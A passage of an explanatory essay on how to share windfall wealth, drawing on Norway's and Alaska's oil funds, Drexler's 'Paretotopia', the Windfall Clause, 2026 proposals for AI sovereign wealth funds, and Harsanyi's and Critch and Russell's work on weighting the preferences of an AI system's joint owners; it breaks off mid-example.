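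A government that wanted the best outcome for the worst-off generation would do the opposite and give the money to the present generation, which is the poorest in this example. Both rules gave Paul the entire $1,000 because he was poorer and the amount was the same whoever received it. They give different answers for Norway because waiting increases the amount there is to share.

The percentage limit also has a practical weakness because it permits more spending whenever markets rise. The IMF reports that the fund grew from about 400% of mainland GDP (the economy without oil, gas and shipping) in 2023 to about 490% in 2024, so 3% of the fund rose from 12% to 14.7% of mainland GDP. The IMF (2025) also warns that spending is rising and tends to increase in good times. It concludes that changing the 3% figure would only partly solve these problems.

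Norway's finance ministry wants to keep spending from the oil fund clearly below 3% of its value in good years, as MojaNorwegia, a news site for Poles in Norway, reported in May 2026. *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* (Solsvik and Wagner, 2026) puts the planned withdrawal at 583.4 billion kroner for 2026 and 608.4 billion for 2027, both about 2.7% of the fund. A good reason for that margin is that the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the government proposed to withdraw in all of 2027.

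### When a payment becomes a baseline

Alaskans could not lose a dividend until the state began paying one. More than 600,000 people now get it each year, and many make plans that depend on it. Fortune describes a woman who expected to pay a $2,600 bill with her dividend and her two sons' dividends.

Since 2017 Alaska's legislature has set the amount of the dividend in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The Juneau Empire called the 2023 dividend one of that year's biggest battles.

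| Year | Payment per person | Includes energy relief? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) confirmed a payment of $1,000. That was a gain of $1,000 compared with no dividend and a loss of $702 compared with the previous year's. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, so anyone who had counted on that was about $2,900 short. Compared with all earlier dividends, the payment was the smallest after inflation, as KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported.

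Public services depend on the same money. The fund is worth $91.9 billion and provides about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), a partly AI-drafted summary of the fund's annual report. The 2025 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million, compared with $1.4 billion for the education department and $1.1 billion for the health department, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). At that rate, Dunleavy's $3,900 dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than both departments together.

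For 2026 he proposed a dividend of roughly $3,600. KTOO reports that this would have used about half of the state's savings, and that some lawmakers wanted to spend the money on schools instead. The legislature kept the basic dividend at $1,000 and added the energy relief. In September, Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) described a renewed fight over the state's finances, even though the fund had done well.

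People who rely on public services have a different baseline from people who rely on dividends, and the two baselines can conflict. Suppose Alaska spent $1.4 billion on schools and $0.7 billion on dividends last year, and has only $1.9 billion for both this year. Every possible budget leaves someone with less than before, so a rule that nobody may lose forbids them all if the baseline is last year, but permits almost any of them if the baseline is Alaska before oil. A fund that paid out profits from AI could create similar claims, and anyone who forbids an AI system to make people worse off must also choose a baseline.

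It is hard to tell how much of the pressure for large dividends comes from people defending what they already had. The Juneau Empire found that since 2020, lawmakers had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. This suggests that politicians expect dividends to win votes, but a completely new payment might please voters just as much. The frequent comparisons with earlier dividends are more direct evidence that people treat past payments as a baseline, though they come from news reports, not a survey.

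Alaska's supreme court faced a similar question about baselines in 1980. The legislature had also exempted residents from a third of their income tax for each year they had lived in the state, so they paid none after three years. The court struck down the exemption but upheld the dividend plan, each by three votes to two. Only Chief Justice Rabinowitz was in both majorities. He thought the exemption, unlike the dividend, could look like a penalty for moving to Alaska.

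Suppose Ruth and Sam each owe $300 in tax. The exemption saves Ruth $300 and Sam $100. A dividend of $300 for Ruth and $100 for Sam would leave each of them with the same amount of money as the exemption does. The exemption looks like a penalty on Sam only if we take paying no tax as the baseline. If we start from the tax he already owed, he gains $100 either way.

People can also come to treat public services as a baseline. In Norway's budget talks for 2027, four parties agreed to keep the annual cap on patients' medical fees at its current level, although the government had proposed raising it. MojaNorwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported on 25 November that their deal was still five votes short of a majority. Money from the fund covered 26.8% of government spending in the original 2026 budget. A large cut in withdrawals would therefore mean higher taxes, more borrowing or the loss of services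 that people already use.

Alaska's lawmakers may have found a way to pay more in one year without raising expectations for the next, by adding energy relief to the ordinary dividend. They did this in 2022, 2024 and 2026, all election years, and the Petersburg Pilot called the 2024 addition a one-time bonus. But when the payment fell to $1,000 in 2025, KMXT compared it with a 2024 "dividend" of roughly $1,700, which included the bonus.

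## A thousandfold increase in wealth from AI

Oil made Alaska and Norway richer, but they still faced hard choices between dividends and schools, or between this generation and the next. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI could produce a windfall so large that people would have little reason to fight over their shares. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) expects AI to automate almost any human task, including research. He asks what rival countries and companies would do if they foresaw a thousandfold increase in resources, and he calls outcomes where they all gain enormously "Paretotopia".

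### Two rivals and a growing total

Suppose countries A and B each have half a unit of resources. While the total stays at one unit, A can gain only what B loses. If the total grows to 1.5, both can gain, but A could also take all the growth and leave B with its original half unit, or 33% of the total. If the total grows to 1,000 and A takes all the growth, B's half unit is only 0.05% of the total. So as the total grows, a guarantee that nobody will lose anything protects a smaller share for B, just as it did for Paul when the windfall was larger.

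Drexler uses logarithmic utility to measure what the two sides gain. The table shows the gains for three ways of dividing each total.

| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B take half each | A 0.41, B 0.41 | A 6.91, B 6.91 |
| A takes 90% of the total | A 0.99, B −1.20 | A 7.50, B 5.30 |
| A takes all the growth | A 0.69, B 0 | A 7.60, B 0 |

When total wealth grows by half, A can have 90% of the new total only by making B much poorer than before. After a thousandfold increase, A can have 90% and still leave B with 200 times what it started with. Drexler imagines a world where the billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while even the poorest people have orbital spacecraft.

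A also has less to gain from greed. Half of the thousand units is a thousand times what A had at first, which is almost ten doublings, and taking all the growth would add only one more doubling.

### How much risk is the extra doubling worth?

Drexler points out that trying to take everything could start a conflict. He doesn't say how likely a conflict must be to make the attempt a mistake, but his assumptions let us work it out. Suppose the attempt fails with probability p, and failure leaves A with only its original half unit. Then it is a bad bet if

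(1 − p) × 7.60 < 6.91,

which is true whenever p is above 9.1%. If failure also cost A 90% of what it started with, a 7% risk would be enough to put it off. A conflict could be far worse than that, since Drexler mentions global destruction as one possible result.

The risk that A should be willing to run depends on how much growth it expects.

| Growth in the total | Largest risk worth running to take all the growth |
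|---|---|
| 3.5% (about one ordinary year) | 49% |
| 50% | 42% |
| Twofold | 37% |
| Thousandfold | 9.1% |
| Millionfold | 4.8% |

These figures support Drexler's claim that very large growth changes the incentives, but they depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If A valued every unit of resources equally, the answer would be 50% in every row, because all the growth would always be worth twice as much as half of it. Some people do value resources this way, such as someone who wants there to be as many happy people as possible and could use each additional planet to support more of them.

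The 9.1% figure also assumes only two parties. If ten equal parties share a thousandfold increase, an equal split still gives each a thousand times what it had, but a party that took all the growth would have almost ten thousand times as much. It should then accept a risk of up to 25% to try to take it all. With a hundred parties the figure is 40%, and with a thousand it is 50%. Someone who tries to rob 999 others will probably face more resistance than someone who tries to rob one. But the claim that there is little left to gain beyond a fair share is much weaker with many parties than with the two in Drexler's diagram.

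Another difficulty is that logarithmic utility discourages resistance as well as greed. If A announces that it will take 90% of the thousand units, B would gain 5.30 by giving in and 6.91 by forcing an equal split, so B should fight only if the risk of ending up with no gain is below 23%. If A offers B just 1%, B should be willing to run a risk of up to 57%. A can therefore expect strong resistance to a very small offer, but it might get away with a fairly lopsided one if it moves first. Drexler concludes that each party should aim for an outcome that looks "at least reasonably fair" to the others. This rules out the most extreme splits but still allows a wide range of unequal ones.

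### Status, power and gradual growth

Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, discusses several limits of the argument, including that people value some things only because they have more of them than others do. Drexler thinks great abundance would reduce this problem somewhat, since everyone could live well even if large differences in wealth persisted. But suppose A cared only about its share of the total. An equal split would leave that share at half, as before. If a failed attempt to take everything also left both sides where they started, A would lose nothing by trying, however small its chance of success.

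Power over other people is a harder problem, and the essay says that it "remains problematic". A country with 900 units could use them to take country B's 100, which are worth accepting only if B can keep them. Drexler replies that good enough defensive technology could keep B safe despite the difference in resources. He leaves the case for this to other work, so it is probably the least secure part of the argument.

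He also acknowledges that logarithmic utility doesn't describe how people see huge changes in wealth. It implies that someone living on $100,000 a year would care as much about the difference between $100 million and $200 million as about the difference between $100,000 and $200,000. Most people would care far more about doubling what they have now. For ordinary consumption, this helps Drexler's case, because it suggests the last doubling matters even less than the model implies.

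But the essay stresses that this helps only if people in effect decide on the whole increase in a single step. If the thousandfold growth arrives as ten doublings and the rivals argue over each of them separately, A should risk up to 37% each time. At the usual growth rate of 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years, so nobody has had to make such a decision before. It is unclear whether AI would lead people to face a single decision. Even if historians saw the growth as fast, governments could still decide how to share it one annual budget at a time.

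### Reasons to promise everyone a share

Drexler appeals to rivals' self-interest. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for reasons to share that would persuade people with quite different politics. They assume that someone will build AI far more capable than humans, but don't argue that this is likely.

One reason is compensation for risk. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If there is some chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, its developers expose her to that danger without asking her, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits if all goes well. This changes what it means to leave her no worse off. Suppose she has a 10% chance of losing everything she has, which is worth V to her. Promising that she will keep it if things go well doesn't make up for that risk. She must also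 gain something worth at least V/9 in the other 90% of cases, and more if the risk is higher.

A further reason is that nobody knows who will win. Suppose A and B are equally likely to develop the AI first, and the winner will take all the growth. Under logarithmic utility, each has an expected utility gain of 3.80 from this gamble, compared with 6.91 from agreeing beforehand to share equally. The agreement is a Pareto improvement before either knows who will win. Once A has won, it no longer is, because sharing would only make A worse off.

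But people aren't equally ignorant about who will win. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that some places are less likely than others to produce advanced AI. If A has a 95% chance of winning, it should refuse an equal split and hold out for at least 68% of the total, while B should accept anything above 0.07%. Any split between those limits is better for both than the gamble, so the argument from ignorance protects B very little if everyone can see that A is well ahead.

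They apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. This is a reason to agree in advance on rights that the winner cannot take away.

### When a tiny share is enough

Bostrom and colleagues' most original argument is about "epsilon-magnanimity", which they name after the mathematicians' symbol for a very small positive number. In a rich enough world, a tiny fraction of resources could satisfy many wishes that people now neglect because of the cost. If an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, it would matter enormously that it gave something, but it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

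They estimate how large world output would have to be for 5% of it to provide every person with $40,000 a year. The payments would cost about $304 trillion a year for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, which requires output of about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. The range reflects two ways of comparing prices between countries. The same payments would have cost more than twice the world's output in 2017, but would cost less than 0.4% of output after a thousandfold increase.

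A 50- to 75-fold increase is about six doublings, which would take more than 200 years at the past century's rate of 35 years for each doubling of output per person. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks output could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. This forecast is very speculative, but the calculation about shares doesn't depend on when the growth happens.

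The number of recipients might matter more than the timing. If some AI systems have interests of their own, and anyone can copy them cheaply, a fund meant for 7.6 billion people could soon have a trillion claimants. The paper suggests rules about creating new minds partly for this reason.

Epsilon-magnanimity also works only for wishes that nobody opposes for any reason other than cost. If one group wants to build on a sacred hill and another wants it left alone, no amount of money can give both groups what they want. Where epsilon-magnanimity does work, it sets a minimum but doesn't determine how to share the rest. After everyone has received $40,000, whoever controls the other 95% of output could share it equally or keep it all.

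### The Windfall Clause

Bostrom's common good principle, proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that developers should build superintelligence for the common good of humanity. The principle doesn't specify how much a company should give away. The windfall clause is one attempt to fill this gap, and its name also comes from the book, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020).

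*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed proposal under which an AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The report defines windfall profits as roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the total output of all countries. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product. The report offers the following brackets as an illustration.

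| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits within this bracket | Total due at the top of the bracket, as a share of all profits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

O'Keefe and his co-authors expect world output to be $268 trillion in 2060. A company that made $5 trillion in profit that year would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Spread equally over ten billion people, that is about $49 each. For one company's donation to reach 5% of world output, the fraction in Bostrom's example, its profits would have to exceed 16% of world output. O'Keefe and his co-authors find it hard to imagine any firm passing 10%.

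The clause specifies how a company should divide its profits between its shareholders and everyone else, although the particular rates are only examples. It doesn't specify how to divide everyone else's part. The report raises the question of whether each country or each person should get the same amount, or whether poor countries should get more or be paid sooner. If every country got an equal share, a person in a country of 100,000 people would receive 10,000 times as much as a person in a country of one billion.

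O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law allows directors to sign such a contract because it costs little in expectation and may win goodwill from employees, customers and governments. The expected cost is low because windfall profits are so unlikely. This makes it easier for a company to sign early, but gives it more reason to refuse as a windfall becomes more probable. They suggest letting firms with a better chance of a windfall promise smaller donations, which would help to get signatures from the firms that matter most but also reduce what those firms had to share.

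### What politicians and AI companies propose

The 2026 proposals give more detail on how to raise the money. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published in June by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies. The stock would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. At first, 5% of the fund's value could go to Americans each year in equal payments, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The bill would also create a seven-member commission that could use the fund's votes to block companies' decisions, so the bill would share some power as well as money.

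The bill fixes the public's stake at half and leaves later spending fairly open. Sanders mentions health care, education and housing as possible uses if the fund grows. The announcement says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lose value. This is true only in that the government wouldn't owe anyone money. If the stock fell by half, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and the same rule would pay about $515 a person. Fortune (2026) lists falling stock prices among the questions such a fund would have to deal with.

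The tax wouldn't be a Pareto improvement if the baseline is what shareholders own now. Sanders implicitly rejects that baseline by arguing that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and on the creative work of tens of millions of people. The Hoover Institution objects that Norway built its fund from oil revenue, whereas this bill would transfer equity from private companies. The objection is partly right, because nobody created Norway's oil, while investors paid for the computers and the staff. But most of the people whose writing trained the models received nothing, so it isn't obvious that shareholders should start with a claim to everything.

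Prospect raises the more basic question of whether there is a windfall yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit while spending enormous sums on computing power. High share prices reflect expected profits, and a fund that held those shares would be gambling on the public's behalf.

OpenAI has also proposed a fund, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Next Web (2026), the fund would get part of its starting money from AI companies, invest in AI firms and other businesses that use the technology, and distribute the returns to American citizens. This resembles Alaska's dividend, but with money from AI companies instead of oil. The proposal names the recipients but, according to a machine-written wiki entry also titled *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), specifies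 no size or formula for the fund.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later proposed putting 5% of the company's equity into an American sovereign wealth fund, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth about $147 per American, and paying out 5% of the stake each year would give each person about $7 a year.

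Comparing a 5% stake with a 50% stake illustrates the point Bostrom and his colleagues made. In the companies that Sanders wants to tax, a 5% public stake would now pay about $103 a person each year, and a 50% stake about $1,030. Neither amount would change most people's lives. If the companies' value grew a thousandfold and prices stayed the same, the payments would be $103,000 and $1.03 million. Going from nothing to $103,000 a year would then matter far more to most people than going from $103,000 to $1.03 million.

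Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, bases its recommendations on how many people lose their jobs. If unemployment is around 5%, Anthropic would support training and wage insurance, and let existing investment accounts for the public hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, its priority is more generous unemployment insurance. If unemployment rises to unprecedented levels, Anthropic suggests governments might need new taxes and perhaps a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or some way of sharing equity, though it says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

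Most of the measures for the milder cases protect workers against losses, so they concern the baseline more than the division of the gains. An unemployed worker might get back most of her old wage while shareholders kept everything else. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would consider funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify a share for the public in the most extreme scenario, the one closest to Drexler's.

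Other proposals differ over what people should receive. Altman now favours "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to AI's productive power instead of cash, while Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out "universal high income" checks, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). If people could freely sell their share of computing power, the two would be much the same, just as it made no difference whether Ann and Ben began with clamshells or with food of the same market value. If they couldn't sell it, someone with little use for AI would benefit less from an equal share than the founder of a software company. Neither name specifies how large the share would be.

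The funds proposed by Sanders and OpenAI would pay only Americans. Anthropic's framework also covers only the United States, though Anthropic says its principles are meant to be global. Under the American funds, the girl in Azerbaijan would share the risk but receive no payments. The Windfall Clause would at least let its designers include her, and the Windfall Clause report treats a global scheme as a sensible default.

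### Would markets share the gains by themselves?

As with the castaways, even perfect markets guarantee only an efficient outcome, which could leave billions as poor as they are now. Optimists might hope that governments need only stop any single company from controlling superintelligent AI, tax activities that harm other people, and leave the rest to trade, but these measures don't guarantee a fair outcome. If a government first transfers enough wealth to make the outcome fairer, the added fairness comes mostly from the transfer rather than from trade.

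A defender of markets can accept this and reply that we already have governments that tax and spend, and that their revenue may grow with the economy. A government that collected 30% of an income a thousand times larger could afford to be generous. This seems a reasonable place to start, and it avoids inventing new institutions in a hurry. But it assumes that governments could still tax the owners of the AI, which may be difficult if the owners become much more powerful than the governments. It also leaves out everyone whose government has no AI companies to tax.

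### Compromise between people who want different things

Drexler's argument works best for people who would eventually have enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers futures in which abundance isn't enough. Its premise is that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, a world where everyone is a hundred times richer might still be much worse than it could have been.

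Moorhouse and MacAskill don't infer that a very good future is unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because people design them. People might likewise aim for a good future if nearly everyone came to accept the right moral view and acted on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that only some people would, and that they would then have to trade or compromise with the rest. Ord, in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves people with different moral views each thinking that the world is better or that their own duties are better satisfied.

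Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight for control, each side expects an outcome worth 50. They could instead choose the ways of reducing suffering that interfere least with nature, which would give each side 60 for certain. The gain comes from the difference in their aims, so it doesn't require logarithmic utility, though it does require that the aims aren't exact opposites.

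As with the $1,000, compromise doesn't settle where on the frontier people should end up. Suppose winning the fight is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. A side with an 80% chance of winning would expect 80 from fighting and reject a deal worth 60. The weaker side would expect 20 and might accept 30.

The division also depends on what people want. Suppose A has logarithmic utility, while B cares about how many happy people there will ever be and so values every unit of resources equally. They begin with half a unit each and bargain over a total of 1,000. Nash's rule would give A about 15% and B about 85%. A does very well by its own standards, with almost 300 times what it started with, and B gets most of the resources because extra units never become less valuable to it. This is encouraging for a small group with ambitious and good moral aims, but an equally ambitious group with terrible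 aims would get the same share.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could cancel or even reverse the gains from compromise. The same difference in values makes this danger worse. If offered half the total, A should risk a conflict to get all the growth only if the chance of failure is below 9.1%, while B should risk one if the chance is below 50%. A therefore has good reason to believe B's threat to fight, and to give B more than half to prevent a conflict. If people expect such threats to work, some may adopt extreme demands, or pretend to have them, before the bargaining begins.

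## One AI system with two owners

Rivals who agree to share the gains from AI might also share a single AI system, and would then have to decide what it should do when they want different things. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations in this position, and a couple with a household robot. If agreeing on a shared system is too hard, each side will probably get its own, and nations that race to build one first will have less time to make their systems safe.

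Suppose Alice and Bob own an AI system together and want to give it one objective for all its later decisions. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under some assumptions about risk, an objective that satisfies the Pareto principle has to be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, deals with prospects, which are options whose outcomes may depend on chance. Applied to Alice and Bob, the theorem has three premises:

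- Each owner ranks prospects by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
- The system also ranks prospects by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- The Pareto principle applies to prospects. If one prospect is at least as good as another for both owners, the system ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for one of them.

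Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Let each owner's utility be 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Let the system's utility be 0 when both owners get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. Take any outcome with utility a for Alice and b for Bob, and compare two coin tosses.

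| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | a for Alice, b for Bob | 0 for both |
| Second toss | a for Alice, 0 for Bob | 0 for Alice, b for Bob |

Each owner has the same chances under both tosses, so the system must rank the tosses equally. If V(a, b) is the system's utility for the original outcome, this means

V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

Alice finds a utility of a exactly as good as a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability a and the worst one otherwise. If Bob gets his worst outcome either way, the system must rank these equally too, so V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). The same argument works for Bob, and therefore

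V(a, b) = a·V(1, 0) + b·V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum. Alice's weight, V(1, 0), is how highly the system ranks giving Alice her best outcome and Bob his worst. The premises require the weight to be positive but don't determine how large it is.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Alice can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which isn't true when they are dividing a fixed sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs avoid this assumption but are less intuitive and can allow more than one set of weights.

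The theorem also holds for larger groups. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies it to an AI system meant to serve everyone. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post defends the third premise by arguing that it would be odd to say that every member of a group prefers A to B but the group doesn't.

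The second premise rules out some alternatives, such as maximising the expected product of the owners' utilities. A system that did this would prefer a guaranteed utility of 0.4 for each owner, with a product of 0.16, to a coin toss that gives one owner 1 and the other 0, because the product would be 0 however the coin landed. But both owners would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The system could avoid this mistake by multiplying their expected utilities instead, which gives 0.25 for the toss, but then it would no longer rank prospects by expected utility.

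Fixed weights also let the owners gain from caring about different things. Suppose the system must make two decisions. Getting her way on the first is worth 10 to Alice, while getting his way is worth 1 to Bob. For the second, the numbers are reversed. Applying Nash's rule to each decision separately would mean tossing a coin both times, giving each owner an expected value of 5.5. With equal weights, each owner wins the decision they care about more and gets 10. They would also get 10 each under Nash's rule if they bargained over both decisions together, which is a good reason to agree on the system's objective before it starts work.

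### Splitting a dollar

To see how much the weights matter, suppose Alice and Bob have nothing and their system has a dollar to divide. Let w be Alice's weight, 1 − w Bob's weight, and x Alice's share of the dollar. If utility is linear in money, the system maximises

w·x + (1 − w)(1 − x).

When the weights are equal, this comes to 0.5 for every split, so all the splits tie. Alice gets the whole dollar if her weight is 0.51, and Bob gets it if her weight is 0.49.

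If both owners have logarithmic utility and Alice's weight is w, the system chooses her share x of the dollar to maximise w·ln x + (1 − w)·ln(1 − x). The maximum is where w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w. A weight of 0.7 therefore gives Alice 70 cents. Every split that gives both owners something results from some choice of weights, so choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the split.

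In the 2020 essay *Comparing Utilities*, the researcher Abram Demski imagines two people who will destroy a dollar unless they agree how to split it. Nash's rule gives them 50 cents each, however much either claims to want the money. Harsanyi's theorem can explain this split as the result of giving the two people equal weights. But with linear utility, equal weights would explain a 40–60 split just as well. Demski concludes that Nash's rule is far more useful because it picks one split, while Harsanyi's theorem can justify any rational outcome after the fact.

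The weights needed to explain Nash's choices also change from case to case. One unit of Rita's logarithmic utility counted for about 24 units of Paul's when they shared $1,000, but it would have to count for about 100 if they shared $1.

Better information about the owners wouldn't determine the weights, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Narens and Skyrms point out that two people who know each other's preferences perfectly still face this problem. An AI system that could predict every choice Alice and Bob would make would face it too.

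A moral principle can supply weights if we think people's wellbeing is comparable. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of wellbeing, and show that everyone's utility then counts equally on a common scale. But joint owners may not want to be impartial. If Alice paid for nine tenths of the system, she may expect it to do more for her than for her co-owner.

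Even with equal weights, the theorem adds up utilities, which may not be amounts of wellbeing. Sen objected that it therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing. Suppose each owner's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If both have a wellbeing of five, their utilities add up to 4.47, but if one has ten and the other zero, the sum is only 3.16. People with this utility function would also refuse to bet their wellbeing on double or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it an important result in itself that how cautious we should be about risks to one person determines how much we should care about inequality between people.

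Demski notes that adding up utilities can also penalise generosity. Suppose Alice gets a share x of a dollar and Bob gets the rest. Bob's utility is the logarithm of his own share, while Alice cares about Bob as much as herself, so her utility is ln x + ln(1 − x). A system that adds the two utilities counts Bob's share twice and gives Alice only 33 cents, though she would prefer an equal split. One reader replied that this is how it should be, because Alice benefits whenever Bob does. But if the owners know the system works this way, each has a reason to appear selfish.

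### Putting both owners on one scale

One way to set the weights is to convert each owner's utilities to a common scale. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes that without this step, an owner could get more weight just by multiplying their declared utilities by a larger number. Relative utilitarianism uses range normalization, which makes each owner's utilities run from 0 to 1. Variance normalization instead gives each owner's utilities the same variance, a measure of their spread around the average.

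Suppose the system is a household robot that can spend Saturday on one of three jobs.

| Job | Utility to Alice | Utility to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Weeding the garden | 10 | 3 |
| Painting the kitchen | 5 | 10 |
| Washing the car | 0 | 0 |

After range normalization, the garden scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the kitchen scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the robot paints the kitchen. But if Alice falsely claims that a painted kitchen is worth nothing to her, the kitchen's score drops to 1 and the robot weeds the garden. Demski thinks that, in the extreme, an owner's best strategy is to rate everything as either 0 or 1.

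The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalization in 2013. It is appealing because exaggerating spreads out someone's utilities, which reduces how much each unit counts. If the three jobs are equally likely, Alice's lie shrinks her scale by 13%. This penalty does not always deter lying. Alice's lie still changes the result in her favour, and she can see that it will if she knows Bob's numbers. The example contradicts Demski's claim that variance normalization makes honesty the best policy as long as everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.

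Under both methods, an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose Alice points out that the robot could throw away Bob's record collection, with a utility of −20 for Bob and 0 for her. Bob's scale now runs from −20 to 10, so the difference between the garden and the kitchen shrinks from 0.7 to 0.23 for him. The garden scores 1.77 and the kitchen still scores 1.5, so the robot weeds the garden. Variance normalization leads to the same switch if the four jobs are equally likely. Alice and Bob would therefore have to agree on which options count before they could agree on a scale.

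*Fair Utilitarianism* instead chooses the scale based on its consequences. Among other things, it requires that a transfer from a rich population to a poor one count as an improvement. This seems a more honest way to set weights than hoping a formula will be neutral, but it will appeal only to owners who already accept the requirement.

### When the owners disagree about the facts

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed on how likely each outcome is. Critch found that if they disagree, fixed weights can leave both worse off by their own estimates. An efficient system must give more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs better predict what the system observes. After each observation, it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to it. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can rescale them to add up to one.

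| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to what the system observed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight × probability | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| New weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A second observation like this one would raise Alice's weight to 0.94. If the owners instead gave the second observation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the weights would go back to 0.5 each.

The new weights come from the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Critch explains the change in weights as the system settling a bet between the owners. The change doesn't mean that Alice's aims are more likely to be the right ones.

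Suppose the system will divide the dollar after checking whether it rained overnight. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. With logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, Alice gets 80 cents if it rained and 20 cents if it didn't, while Bob gets the rest. Each expects an 80% chance of 80 cents and a 20% chance of 20 cents. Each values this as much as a certain 61 cents, so both would accept the bet over an equal split.

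Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that the weights have to shift in this way. They consider plans that say what the system will do after each possible observation. Because the owners can also choose between plans by lottery, every efficient plan maximises

Alice's starting weight × Alice's expected utility + Bob's starting weight × Bob's expected utility,

where each owner's expected utility uses that owner's own beliefs. We can split this sum into one part for each possible observation. In the part for rain, Alice's expected utility if it rains is multiplied by her starting weight and by the probability she gives to rain, and likewise for Bob. The system can decide what to do after rain separately from what to do after a dry night, so it should make each part as large as possible. This amounts to using the shifted weights.

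If the owners have the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case.

### A bet about a cake

In Critch and Russell's main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

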